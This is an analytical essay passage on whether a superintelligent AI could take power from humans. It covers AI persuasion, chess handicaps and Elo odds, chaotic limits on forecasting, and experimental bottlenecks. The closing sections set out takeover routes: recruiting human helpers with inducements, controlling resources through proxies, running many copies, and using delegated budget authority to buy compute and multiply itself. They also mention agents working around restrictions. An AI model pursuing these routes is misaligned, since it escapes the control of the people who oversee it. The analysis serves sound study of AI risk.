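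Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning has held up less well than the wording of their claim. They offered persuasion as an area where people were already close to the limit, but in text conversations people clearly were not. An AI seeking power also wouldn't need to persuade people to act against their self-interest, because it could recruit helpers by offering things they really wanted. The peoples who joined Cortés against the Aztecs believed that the alliance served them.

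For now, AI's ability to persuade strengthens whoever deploys it. Hackenburg and colleagues expect influence to go to the campaigns and companies with the best systems, or to the developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. They also list obstacles, such as reaching people and holding their attention. Policy conversations in the experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long arguing about policy with a stranger without being paid.

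### Chess without a queen

Grace sees no reason to assume that greater intelligence eventually overcomes advantages such as money and position. Chess at material odds is a good way to test this separately, because the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or the queen and has only skill to make up for it.

Chess ratings help to express the trade-off. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

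1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. If starting without a certain piece costs as much as h rating points, then d − h takes the place of d. Suppose, purely for illustration, that h is 800. A player with a lead of 1,200 points would still score 91%. With a lead of 800 the game would be even, and with a lead of 400 the expected score would be 9%.

Chess engines have beaten strong human players after giving up a knight, but a rook or a queen is a much harder handicap to overcome. An extra piece also helps good players more than poor ones, so a master who starts a queen ahead hardly ever loses, while a beginner often does. Resources protect the weaker side only if it knows how to use them. In a contest with AI, people would start with nearly all the resources, and they know how to use them far better than a gorilla would.

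Grace also uses chess ratings to compare people's abilities. The gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random is, on very rough guesses, between 400 and 2,800. If people differ that much in ability generally, the fact that the cleverest don't run the world is stronger evidence against a link between intelligence and power than the small range of Swedish test scores suggests. But chess ratings reflect years of practice at one game, so they may exaggerate how much people differ in broader abilities.

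A closed game such as chess can make superior ability look more or less powerful than it is elsewhere. Both players see the whole board, and neither can change the rules, call in allies or unplug the other. Calculating speed matters a great deal and luck very little, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think games give people the wrong idea about superintelligence. But chess also limits what skill can gain. An engine that gives up its queen can get another only by promoting a pawn, while a skilful person outside chess can start with very little and gain more, as Cortés did by recruiting allies.

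### Chance, chaos and slow experiments

Some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, for example. Grace gives the example of a fork, which already does about 95% of what a fork could do, so even a brilliant designer could hardly make one twice as good.

Other tasks are too complicated for extra intelligence to help much. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is useless. If they double every τ days, an error of size e reaches the largest tolerable size, E, after

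τ × log₂(E / e)

days. With errors that double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Politics doesn't follow an equation like this, but it may have similar limits, and long, intricate plans for seizing power would run into them.

Experiments slow things down too. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, then instant thinking would make the project

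1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. A drug project that is 20% thinking would speed up by a quarter, while a mathematical project that is 95% thinking would go twenty times as fast. This helps to explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs, which the formula ignores, but it can't remove them all. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of the facts it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They add that societies probably won't let AI developers run rapid experiments on people and institutions.

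These limits make it unlikely that a superintelligence could do whatever it liked. But they also apply to people, so they offer the weaker side little protection. As Grace notes, contests usually leave plenty of room for improvement, because a contestant only has to be better than the opponent. Humans took the gorillas' forests even though they couldn't forecast the weather a month ahead. People would be safer if they had comparable AI on their side, as in Grace's example of incredible AI prosecutors facing equally incredible AI defence lawyers.

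### What would have to change

The humans who displaced gorillas pursued their own aims. For the comparison to fit, AI systems would have to work for long periods toward goals that nobody had given them. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task has taken a small step in that direction, but someone else still set its goal.

AI systems would also need resources that people couldn't easily take back. At present, companies or governments own the computers, the electricity and the income. An AI wouldn't need legal ownership if it had practical control, for example through people who held property on its behalf.

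Having large numbers is the easiest condition for AI to meet, since developers can run as many copies of a system as their computers allow. Grace observes that AI systems with the combined ability of a few geniuses probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems with the ability of a million civilisations probably could. The copies would have to work well together, though. In the summer contest on Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

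An AI could gain everything else through the authority people delegate to it. If it manages a company's budget, it can buy computing power and put more copies of itself to work, all with permissions the company granted for ordinary business reasons. People can withdraw authority only if they notice that something is wrong and can manage without the system. They withdrew it from Cruise, whose passengers could take other taxis.
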